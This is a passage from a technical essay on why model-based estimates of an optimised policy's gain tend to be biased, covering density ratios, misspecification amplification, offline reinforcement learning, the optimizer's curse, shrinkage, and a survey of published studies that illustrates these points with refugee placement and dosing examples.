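*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives an ageing population as an example of drift. A hospital's patients get older whether or not it uses a model, so *p*(*x*) changes even if the hospital keeps its old policy. Under the induced shift alone, *p*(*x*) stays fixed, and the distribution of decisions changes only when the policy does.

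Performative prediction, a field that began with *Performative Prediction* (2020), studies reactions to deployment. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation system that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. The prediction may have been right when few drivers took that road, but the drivers' response changes the true relationship between route and travel time. Something similar could happen if a policy sent every French speaker to a town with only a few jobs that need French.

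Drift and reactions to the model can occur together. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) represent the new data as a mixture of two distributions, one that depends on the deployed model and one that changes for outside reasons. They argue that real shifts are "rarely purely endogenous", meaning that the model is seldom their only cause.

The induced shift can also occur alongside a reaction, as in another example from Kehrenberg and colleagues. A bank predicts which customers will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the original prediction is too low. If the bank treats the interest rate as the decision *t*, this part of the problem is an induced shift, because risky customers now get high rates more often than they did in the records. A model that takes the rate into account could in principle predict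 the resulting defaults. But customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer, and the old link between payment patterns and default then no longer holds. Even with many records of risky customers on high rates, the bank could not tell how people behave once they know which payment patterns lead to a lower rate.

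## Why small average error does not bound the error at the chosen decision

The density ratio puts a ceiling on how much a model's error can grow when the optimised policy replaces the historical one. As with the residual itself, weighting past decisions by the ratio *w* gives the average of the squared residual over the new ones. A squared residual is never negative, so raising every weight to the largest ratio, *C*, cannot lower the total:

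$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,\hat\pi(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X,T)\,R(X,T)^2\bigr]\le C\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,T)^2\bigr]$$

The size of an average never exceeds the square root of the average square, so this also limits the bias in the predicted value:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[R(X,\hat\pi(X))]\bigr|\le\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R(X,T)^2]}$$

Suppose a model's typical error on past placements is 5 percentage points. If *C* is 2, the predicted employment rate is off by at most about 7 points. If officers made those placements by drawing lots among 43 towns, *C* is 43 and the limit is about 33 points. When *C* is 400, the limit reaches 100 points, which is too large to constrain a probability. The limit is infinite if the new policy makes decisions in a blind spot, or if it picks a single value on a continuous scale.

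Analysts also don't know the squared residual. The mean squared error they can measure includes luck, which alone contributes 0.24 when the chance of work is 0.6. With 0.24 in the formula, the limit exceeds 100 points once *C* is slightly above 4.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when all of the model's error lies in the pairs with the largest ratio. The dose example is close to this case, because if a policy spread its doses evenly over the last hundredth of the range, the model's squared error would be within about 2% of the limit. At the other extreme, a model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere has the same squared error under every policy.

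One very large ratio can make the limit useless even if it affects few people. Suppose 99% of cases get a decision with a ratio of 2, and 1% get a decision with a ratio of 1,000. Then *C* is 1,000, and a typical error of 5 points gives a limit of 158 points. A version that averages over the ratios does much better. The spurious gain equals the average of (*w* − 1)*R* over past decisions, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

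$$|\text{spurious gain}|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R(X,T)^2]}$$

In this example the first factor is 3.3, and the limit falls to 17 points. *On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* (2025) uses the same two factors to compare treated and untreated groups. It argues that measures based on a model's worst error can be too strict because they don't account for how rarely that error occurs.

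### Misspecification amplification

The worst case can arise even when one of the available models is good, as Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the family contains a function within ε of the truth for every pair, so that its squared error is at most ε² under any policy. Even with unlimited data, least squares can select a different function whose squared error under the new policy is almost *C*ε². They call this misspecification amplification.

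Two functions are enough for their proof. Suppose officers assigned refugees to 100 towns uniformly at random, and every refugee had a 0.5 chance of finding work in any town. A flat model predicts 0.55 in every case. A spiky model correctly predicts 0.5 for 99 towns but predicts 0.999 for the last one, an error of 0.499 on 1% of the data.

| Model | Prediction for last town | Prediction elsewhere | Squared error on past data | Squared error if everyone goes to last town |
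|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Spiky | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.00249 | 0.249 |
| Average of the two | 0.7745 | 0.525 | 0.00137 | 0.075 |

Least squares picks the spiky model over the flat one because its squared error on the past data is slightly lower. If there is no limit on how many people each town can take, the optimised policy then sends everyone to the last town. The model predicts that 99.9% of them will find work, but only half do. The squared error under this policy is just under *C*ε² = 0.25, which is 100 times the error on the past data. The flat model would have been off by 5 percentage points under any policy. A held-out test would not help, because its records have the same mix of towns.

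The argument does not require the two models to be nearly tied on past data. If the spiky model predicts 0.9 for the last town, its squared error on past data is 0.0016, below the flat model's 0.0025. With 33,000 records, least squares would select the spiky model more than 99 times in 100. Its squared error after optimisation would be 0.16, 64 times the flat model's.

As in the dose example, 1% of 33,000 records is enough data to reveal the error to anyone who checks the right place. Least squares still picks the spiky model because it minimises the total squared error across all towns. That total is 82.5 for the flat model, which has a small error on every record, and 52.8 for the spiky model, which has a large error on a few.

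A family with a separate constant for each town would get all 100 right. The theorem shows how bad least squares can be, but Amortila and colleagues leave open how often real problems come near that limit.

### Which part of the error shrinks with more data

For a finite family of |*F*| functions, with outcomes and predictions between −1 and 1, Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the least-squares fit satisfies

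$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,\hat\pi(X))^2\bigr]\le \text{constant}\times\left(C\varepsilon^2+\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

The term containing *N* comes from sampling noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, although the shift makes *N* records only about as informative as *N*/*C* records would be without it. The ε² term comes from misspecification and stays the same as records are added.

If the model family contains the true function, ε is zero and only the sampling part remains. Plain least squares then converges to that function as the sample grows, as long as *C* is finite. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) likewise notes that an ordinary fit of a correctly specified model also gives the best predictions for the new distribution, so the shift becomes a serious problem mainly when the model is misspecified.

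The standard remedy, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000, is to weight each record by its density ratio during the fit. An analyst who knew that everyone would go to the last town would count only that town's records and choose the flat model. But when the policy is optimised, the protein designers' chicken-and-egg problem returns, because the weights depend on the fitted model and the fit depends on the weights.

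Other simple repairs work less well. Mixing the two models in equal parts gives the lowest squared error on past data of any mixture, but its squared error in the last town is still 30 times that of the flat model. Minimising the largest error instead of the average fails when outcomes are noisy. Suppose one person in four finds work, and the choice is between predicting 0.25, which is right, and 0.5. The largest gap between prediction and outcome is 0.75 for the right prediction and 0.5 for the wrong one, so minimising the largest error leads to the wrong prediction.

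### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids the amplification without any information about the new policy. It compares functions two at a time, and only on records where their predictions differ substantially:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,|f_i-g_i|\ge\tau}\Bigl[(f_i-y_i)^2-(g_i-y_i)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>i</sub>* are the two functions' predictions for record *i*, and τ is a threshold, which the main guarantee sets at 3ε. The calculation goes as follows:

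1. Take a candidate *f* and a rival *g*, and drop every record on which their predictions differ by less than τ.
2. On the remaining records, subtract the rival's squared error from the candidate's, and divide the total by *N*.
3. Repeat this for every rival in the family, and keep the candidate's worst result.
4. Choose the candidate whose worst result is lowest.

In the example with 0.999, ε is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.15. The flat and spiky models differ by 0.05 in the first 99 towns, so the method drops all of those records. In the last town they differ by 0.449. The spiky model's squared error there is 0.2465 higher than the flat model's, or about 0.0025 when averaged over all records. The flat model's worst result is zero, from the comparison with itself, so the method chooses it.

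This works in general because the family contains a function, *g*\*, that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Any function that differs from *g*\* by at least 2ε at some pair is at least ε from the truth there, so it cannot be closer to the truth than *g*\* is. Apart from noise, *g*\* therefore never loses a comparison. A function with large errors in a small region loses to *g*\* there, and slightly better predictions elsewhere cannot offset those errors, because the method has dropped the records from elsewhere. Wherever a function differs from *g*\* by less than 3ε, it is within 4ε of the truth.

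With high probability, the squared error under the new policy is then at most

$$17\varepsilon^2+\text{constant}\times\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{N}$$

The misspecification part of the guarantee no longer includes the density ratio, but the sampling part still does. It covers every policy whose largest ratio is at most *C*, including one that an optimiser derives from the fitted function.

A factor of 17 is still large. It improves on the worst case for least squares only when *C* is above 17. With ε at 0.05, the predicted employment rate could still be wrong by 21 percentage points, more than the 14-point gain Bansak and colleagues predicted for refugees. The factor can be reduced to 10, but the sampling part then shrinks more slowly as records accumulate.

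The method needs some function in the family to be close to the truth *everywhere*, not just on average over past data. If the family contained only the spiky model, any method restricted to the family would return it. In the dose example, no line through the origin comes within 50 points of the truth everywhere, so the guarantee is useless there. When ε is unknown, the method can set its threshold from the data, but the guarantee still depends on ε. An analyst who can't check the model on rare pairs has little basis for assuming that ε is small.

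The method drops records depending on which functions it is comparing, so its objective jumps as the functions change. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. They prove their results for finite families and do not test the method on data.

### Families of models with smaller amplification

The density ratio is the same for all families, but some magnify errors less than others. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts the outcome of a decision mainly from the outcomes of similar ones. The paper bounds the error at each candidate decision separately, because choosing the best decision requires accuracy at individual points, while accuracy on average is often enough for ordinary prediction. The analysis assumes that past decisions were drawn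 independently from one distribution and that the list of candidates is finite.

If, as before, some function in the family is within ε of the truth everywhere, then with enough data the fitted model's error at any decision is at most about Λε. Λ is the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which fitting can magnify a function's maximum absolute value. Fitting can therefore turn a mismatch of at most ε into an error of about Λε at some decision, and an optimiser may choose that decision.

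Under mild conditions, Λ is at most the square root of the model's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of parameters that the data and the regularisation leave free. If the effective dimension is 100, Λ can be as large as 10, and an ε of 0.05 can become an error of 0.5. So a more complex model can do worse, even with unlimited data, if ε falls more slowly than Λ rises.

Maran and Szepesvári prove that, for some kernels, Λ grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the regularisation strength. This holds, for example, for one-dimensional periodic kernels that give less weight to faster oscillations, when past decisions are spread evenly. Many popular kernels don't meet the conditions, but periodic versions of them can. The result makes the worst case much milder for these families, though it still requires the error to be small everywhere.

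*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for learners that collect new data as they go and are penalised for moving away from a reference policy. The guarantees include an explicit term for misspecification. An analyst with a fixed set of records can't collect new data to correct the model.

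### Errors over a sequence of decisions

A doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment every month makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next visit. Learning from records of such sequences is called offline reinforcement learning. To estimate the value of a new policy over *H* steps, an analyst can fit a model for the last step, use its predictions as the outcomes for the step before, and continue back to the first. Any error in the model for a later step then becomes an error in the data used to fit the models for earlier steps.

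*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that estimates of a policy's value can be badly wrong even when the model is correctly specified. The paper assumes that every policy's value is exactly linear in *d* known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary least squares is accurate under these assumptions with a modest number of records. Over *H* steps, however, any method may need on the order of (*d*/2)<sup>*H*</sup> records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

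Their example has *d*/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the data. With *d* = 20, the special state's features are the sum of the ten ordinary states' features, divided by √10. One of the two possible actions has the same value in every ordinary state, so the special state's value must be √10 times that value. Taking this action in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the factor of √10 applies again at each step back. Over ten steps, any error at the end is multiplied by 100,000.

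The policy's value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The only evidence for telling them apart is a final reward of +1 or −1, which averages 0 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second, so it takes around ten billion records. The backward method is right on average, but its estimates are extremely noisy.

This example relies on a state with no records, so the density ratio there is infinite. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error that contains the product of the shifts at each step, measured in terms of the features. Over ten steps, that product is 1,024 if each step contributes a factor of 2, but about 2.6 if each contributes 1.1.

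Small density ratios alone do not solve the problem either. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct cases in which the largest ratio grows no faster than *H*³ and the family has only two functions, one of which is exactly right. Even when the records are complete sequences from a single past policy, the number of sequences needed grows exponentially with *H*. Some states have the same value under both functions but lead to different places, and there are so many states that the analyst rarely sees any of them twice. The analyst can do no better than group these states together, and the density ratio in the resulting simplified model is exponentially large.

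Bellman completeness is one condition that helps. It requires the family to contain, for each of its functions, the function obtained by working back one step from it. In ordinary regression, an analyst who suspects that the family is too small can enlarge it. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, points out that enlarging it can backfire here, because the family must then also contain the one-step result of every added function.

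When the family satisfies this condition only approximately, amplification returns. Amortila and colleagues assume that the family can match each one-step result to within ε everywhere, and that the density ratio is at most *C* for every policy the family can produce. The known bound on a standard method's loss then includes a term proportional to ε√*C*. Using disagreement-based regression in the same method removes the factor √*C*, leaving a multiple of ε. If the analyst has only good coverage of the features, rather than bounded density ratios, earlier lower bounds show that no method can avoid the amplification with a reasonable amount of data.

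Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, assume unlimited data to remove sampling noise. They compare the error of the best possible method with that of the best linear function. The two errors can be equal on the historical distribution in ordinary regression, but in sequential problems their ratio depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet worked out exactly how misspecification, limited data and poor coverage combine, or found an algorithm that is both cautious about poor coverage and robust to model error.

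The length of the sequence also matters when a model learns to imitate past decisions instead of valuing new ones, as language models do when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the fitted model with the best one in its family, using a squared distance between the sequences each produces and the real ones. If the family contains the true model, the error of the standard training method does not grow with length. If it does not, the fitted model's squared distance can exceed the best model's by a factor proportional to the number of tokens. Every training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. Another method keeps the factor constant but is impractical to compute. For a simple class of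 language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor.

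## Why the error tends to flatter the chosen decision

The density ratio limits the size of the error at the chosen decision, but not its direction. A model could badly underestimate the decisions it rates highest, and the policy would then do better than predicted. Optimisation makes overestimation more likely, as one line of algebra shows.

Take a single case. Let *t̂* be the decision with the highest prediction and *t*\* the decision with the highest true expected outcome. Then

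$$R(\hat t)=\underbrace{R(t^*)}_{\text{error at the best decision}}+\underbrace{\hat Q(\hat t)-\hat Q(t^*)}_{\text{predicted advantage}}+\underbrace{Q^*(t^*)-Q^*(\hat t)}_{\text{true loss}}$$

Since *R*(*t*\*) is *Q̂*(*t*\*) − *Q\**(*t*\*), the *t*\* terms cancel, leaving *Q̂*(*t̂*) − *Q\**(*t̂*), which is the left-hand side by definition. The predicted advantage is how much higher the predicted outcome is for the model's choice, *t̂*, than for the best decision, *t*\*. It cannot be negative, because *t̂* has the highest prediction. The true loss is how much lower the true outcome is for *t̂* than for *t*\*. It cannot be negative either, because *t*\* has the highest true outcome.

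In the dose example, the best dose is 0.99 and the chosen dose is 1. The line predicts 98.505 at the best dose, where the truth is 100, so the error there is −1.495. The predicted advantage is 0.995 and the true loss is 100:

$$-1.495+0.995+100=99.5$$

The model underrates the best dose and overrates a worthless one, which it predicts to be better by less than one point. That small predicted advantage is enough for the worthless dose to be chosen, so the prediction for the chosen dose is 99.5 points too high.

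The identity also holds for whole policies under capacity limits, if each term is an average over all refugees and *t*\* is the best assignment that the limits allow. Some refugees will then not get their highest-rated town, but the average predicted advantage and the average true loss still cannot be negative.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives a two-part version of the identity above for experiments that compare several treatments. It combines the error at the best decision with the predicted advantage, and calls the true loss "regret". *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits a policy's loss over a sequence of decisions into three parts, which for a single decision rearrange into the same identity.

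### When the prediction is too low

The error at the chosen decision is therefore never lower than the error at the best one. If the model's prediction for the best decision is correct or too high, its prediction for the chosen decision cannot be too low, and it is too high whenever the chosen decision is worse than the best. The prediction for the chosen decision can be too low only if the prediction for the best decision is too low by more than the sum of the chosen decision's predicted advantage over the best one and the true loss from choosing it.

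The fitted model does not affect which decision is truly best. If the model's errors average zero and are unrelated to how good a decision is, then the error at the best decision also averages zero over many cases, and the model's prediction for the decision it chooses is optimistic on average. But errors often depend on how good a decision is. Models that smooth or shrink their predictions tend to pull high values toward the average, so they underestimate the best decisions. Bansak and colleagues suspect this effect in their refugee models.

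Suppose that refugees of one type have a 0.60 chance of work in town A, 0.56 in B and 0.34 in C. The historical policy sent equal numbers to each town, so half found work. Each model below also predicts 0.50 on average, and each underestimates the chance of work in A.

| Model | A | B | C | Choice | Error at A + predicted advantage + true loss | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
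| Shrunken | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.42 | A | −0.05 + 0 + 0 = −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Near miss | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.43 | B | −0.07 + 0.01 + 0.04 = −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Bad miss | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | C | −0.10 + 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

The shrunken model pulls every chance halfway to the average. It still picks the best town, and the true gain is twice the predicted one. The near miss picks the wrong town but still slightly underestimates the gain, because B is almost as good as A. The bad miss sends everyone to the worst town, yet it predicts the same gain as the shrunken model, so we can't tell from the size of a predicted gain which kind of model produced it.

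The analyst cannot judge the new policy by the sign of its predicted gain either. If the analyst uses the model's predictions for both policies, the predicted gain can never be negative, even when the new policy does harm, because the optimiser could always have kept the historical decisions.

Some methods use deliberately pessimistic estimates. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before optimising. Suppose that 236 of 400 refugees found work in town A and 7 of 10 in town B, and that the true chances are 0.60 and 0.45. B has the higher raw rate, 0.70, which is 25 points too high. Subtracting two standard errors from each rate leaves about 0.54 for A and 0.41 for B, so A is chosen, with a prediction that is 6 points too low.

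When the penalties make every prediction too low, the identity also implies that the true loss cannot exceed the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best decision, however little the analyst knows about the bad options. But the penalties have to cover the whole error, and a standard error measures only the part due to noise.

An evaluation method can also make a decision look worse than it is. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and, for each part, scores a decision based on the other four, so the decisions it scores rest on less data than the final one. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) tried it on a 40-dimensional portfolio problem with 100 observations. Scoring the portfolio on the data used to choose it made its cost look too low, while five-fold cross-validation made the cost look too high.

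### The optimizer's curse

Random noise can produce optimism even when every estimate is right on average. In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision delivers and what the decision-maker expected. The surprise tends to be disappointing when people choose the option with the highest noisy estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an "apparent bias" in revenue estimates for investment projects.

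Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The error at any option fixed in advance averages zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The options are equally good, so the true loss in the identity is zero and the whole 0.85 is predicted advantage.

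The overestimate grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Errors that the options share inflate the chosen option's estimate less. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the chosen option's estimate is 5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, as they might be when both estimates rest on the same guess of how much oil a field holds, the average overestimate is zero.

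Averaging over many people does not remove this bias. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an analyst who picks whichever of two options looks better in each of many groups and then averages the winning estimates. The winning estimate tends to be too high in every group, so the errors do not cancel out. A policy that picks a town for each type of refugee has the same structure.

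Smith and Winkler also considered options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The 2006 paper gave disappointments that were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, attributed them to an error in their simulation. The wrong figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the *best* option, whereas disappointment depends on the true value of the *chosen* option. The difference between the old and new figures is therefore the true loss:

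| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Winning estimate minus best option's true value | True loss | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (all equal) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When the options' true values are one unit apart, more than half of the disappointment comes from picking the wrong one. The optimiser's curse shrinks as the gap grows, because the best option is then chosen nearly every time and its estimate is right on average.

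### Why fresh data remove only the noise

In the example with three equal options, measuring the winner again with new data removes the bias. Its first estimate was high because of luck, but the noise in the new data is unrelated to why it won, so the new estimate averages zero, the true value. Collecting more data in the first round also helps. With a hundred times as many records, the noise and the overestimate are both ten times smaller.

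Neither remedy works on a misspecified model. In the dose example, every new set of past doses gives the same line and the same false prediction. Bastani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the residual. When noise is the only problem, the residual at any fixed decision averages zero over repeated samples. It is positive on average at the chosen decision only because the same noise influenced the choice, so choosing on one sample and scoring on another removes this bias. A misspecified model has a residual that does not average to zero, and fitting the same kind of model to a separate sample reproduces it.

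It also matters whether the new data include the chosen decision. The second round in the three-option example measures the winner, but new records from the historical policy would contain few cases of the chosen decision, or none. Giving a single patient the full dose would reveal the line's error, because the outcome would be 0 instead of the predicted 99.5.

### Correcting the estimates by shrinkage

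Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat high estimates sceptically, using Bayes' rule. The analyst first specifies a prior, which is a distribution for the options' true values before seeing the estimates, and how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior, the distribution of the true values given the estimates. The analyst then ranks the options by their posterior means instead of the raw estimates.

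If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation ν, and an estimate *V* has normal noise with standard deviation τ, the posterior mean is

$$m+\frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2+\tau^2}\,(V-m)$$

*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives a general version of this formula, which shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean and shrinks noisier estimates more.

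Suppose employment rates across towns average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An estimate of 56% with 5 points of noise shrinks halfway to the average, to 48%. With 10 points of noise, it shrinks to 43%. An estimate of 52% with only 2 points of noise shrinks to 50%, so that town would rank first. Shrinkage can therefore improve the choice as well as the prediction. When all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking.

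The correction works because the posterior mean is the average true value over all the situations that could have produced the same estimates. The choice depends only on the estimates, so knowing which option won adds no further information about the true values. If three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the noise in each estimate also has a standard deviation of one, the winning estimate averages 1.20 and the winner's true value averages 0.60. The formula halves every estimate in this case, so the winner's corrected estimate also averages 0.60.

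The statistician Philip Dawid made this argument in 1994, as *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts. It requires the analyst to use all the estimates together. Lu and Deng revisit an example with ten options whose true values share a common component, as those of drugs in the same class might. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the winner's estimate is 3.25. Shrinking that estimate on its own gives 0.65, but also accounting for its having beaten nine others gives 0.40. If the errors are more closely correlated than the true values, shrinking the winner's estimate on its own *under*rates the winner.

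The analyst needs a basis for the prior, and Ben-Haim raises this as the main problem with the method. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing between charitable projects, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. With many similar options, the analyst can estimate the prior from the spread of the estimates. If the estimates for 43 towns have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the variance of the true rates is about 49 − 25 = 24, and each estimate should shrink roughly halfway to the mean. With only three options, the estimate of the spread would be very poor.

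A bad prior can make estimates too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies online experiments at Meta, where most effects are small and zero is a practical prior mean. In simulations for the 2026 version of the paper, that prior shrank the estimates too much when true effects were larger. The researchers add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. This did better than the raw estimates for every prior mean they tried, although ordinary shrinkage did better still when effects really were small. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid thought such failures come from a poor prior and not from Bayes' rule itself.

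### What shrinkage cannot repair

The formula shrinks an estimate according to its noise, but a misspecified model can be badly wrong even when its estimates have little noise. In the dose example, τ is zero, so the formula leaves the prediction of 99.5 unchanged.

Adding noise changes little. Suppose there are 1,000 records, luck moves outcomes by 50 points either way, and the analyst's prior for the benefit at the full dose has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The prediction at that dose has a standard error of about 2.7, so combining it with the prior lowers it only to 98.6. With more records, it would fall even less.

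*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the member of the model family closest to the true distribution, even if that member is far from the truth. For a straight line with normal noise, this is the least-squares line, whose slope is 99.5. The posterior would therefore put almost all its probability on a false prediction. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that the posterior of a misspecified model can give ranges for an unknown quantity that are too narrow or too wide.

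An analyst could treat model error as additional noise, which would shrink the predictions more. But this would help only an analyst who already knew not to trust the line at the full dose. Bringing the prediction at that dose down even to 60 would require assuming a typical error of about 40 points there, compared with the line's typical error of 5.8 on past data.

Shrinkage can even create optimism when it acts on a model's coefficients instead of its predictions. In Bastani and colleagues' ridge regression example, each refugee has a score *x* that averages zero. Suppose that each extra point of *x* raises the outcome by 10 in both towns, so the choice of town makes no difference. Almost everyone in the records went to town B, so the data can't separate the general effect of *x* from an effect that exists only in B. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, so it splits the effect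 evenly between the two, assigning 5 to each.

For someone with a score of −1, the model correctly predicts −10 in B but predicts −5 in A, where hardly anyone went. The optimised policy therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A. The predicted average outcome across all refugees is about 2 points too high, even though no assignment could improve outcomes. Pulling a coefficient towards zero lowers the predictions for people with high scores and raises them for people with low scores, and the optimiser chooses A where the predictions have been raised.

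This doesn't contradict the Bayesian guarantee. Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a prior in which the general effect and the effect specific to B are equally likely to be large. Across many problems drawn from that prior, an even split would be right on average. The guarantee covers only that average, so the split can still be wrong in a single problem such as this one, where the effect specific to B is zero.

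## Whether the usual checks rule the bias out

Published studies seldom correct a predicted gain, by shrinkage or any other method. Bastani and colleagues surveyed *Management Science*, a leading journal for work that combines data analysis with optimisation. They searched a business database for the journal's papers from 2015 to 2024 that mentioned data or estimation together with optimisation or policy, and found 875. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, screen the titles and abstracts, using 39 papers they had labelled by hand as examples. A paper qualified if it estimated a model from data, used the model to optimise a decision, and reported the resulting improvement in its abstract. This left 111 papers, which the researchers read in full, and they kept 55.

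Of the 55, 53 used model-based evaluation. Of those, 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to predict its gain. The other 18 predicted the gain using a model of the same family, generally with refitted parameters.

| What the paper did | Papers (of 53) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the model's accuracy | 25 | 47% |
| Cited stable results | 19 | 36% |
| Cited calibration | 7 | 13% |
| Fitted the evaluation model on separate data | 4 | 8% |
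| Gave a confidence interval for the gain | 9 | 17% |
| Tried to correct for the bias | 5 | 9% |

None of the nine confidence intervals allowed for the fact that an optimiser had picked the policy.

The survey shows how many papers were exposed to the bias, but not how large it was in any of them. The predicted gain may be nearly right for a policy that stays close to past practice. The screening also favoured papers that report an improvement in the abstract, so 53 out of 55 is not a rate for the whole journal.

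### The argument for trusting a predicted gain

Bastani and colleagues combine the usual justifications into one argument:

1. The model predicts held-out outcomes accurately, changes little when refitted, and is calibrated. Past decisions were random. Its predictions for decisions that nobody made should therefore have little bias.
2. Alternatively, the model family is rich enough to contain the true relationship, which should also keep the bias small.
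3. The analyst chooses the policy with one sample and fits the evaluation model on another, so the errors in the evaluation have nothing to do with the choice.
4. The predicted gain is therefore close to the true gain.

The conclusion does follow if the predictions are unbiased for every pair of case and decision, because the only remaining error is noise, which a separate sample corrects for. Simple experiments meet this condition. If a company tests three web pages on random groups of visitors to choose one page for everybody, each group's average is an unbiased estimate, and a fresh sample gives an unbiased score for the winner.

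Targeted policies rarely meet this condition, because they rely on a model to predict how each kind of person would respond to each decision. The checks in the first two steps then establish only that the error is small on average over past decisions, or that it would disappear with unlimited data.

### Accuracy, calibration and random assignment

Held-out accuracy limits the average squared error on past decisions, and the density ratio determines how much that error can grow after optimisation. But accuracy can mislead even when every decision is common in the past data, because choosing between towns depends on the difference between two predictions.

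Suppose a refugee's true chance of work is 50% in town A and 46% in town B. One model predicts 47% and 49%, and another predicts 55% and 51%. The first model is off by 3 percentage points in each town and the second by 5, so the first scores better on a held-out test. But the first model wrongly ranks town B above town A, while the second ranks them correctly and gets the 4-point difference right.

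Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, found this trade-off in simulations where they knew the true effects. Choosing the model that best predicted observed outcomes sometimes meant rejecting one that estimated the treatment effect better, even when treatment was assigned at random.

Calibration adds little if the analyst checks it only on average, since the dose example passed that test while its highest prediction was worthless.

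Random assignment makes the people in different towns comparable, but it does not add records for rare pairs or let a straight-line model fit a curved relationship. It does provide what IPW and AIPW need, so it is a better reason to use those methods than to trust a model without them. None of the 53 papers used data from a randomised trial.

### What agreement between refitted models measures

Let *Q̄* be the average of the fitted model *Q̂* over all the samples that the historical policy could have produced. The residual then splits into two parts:

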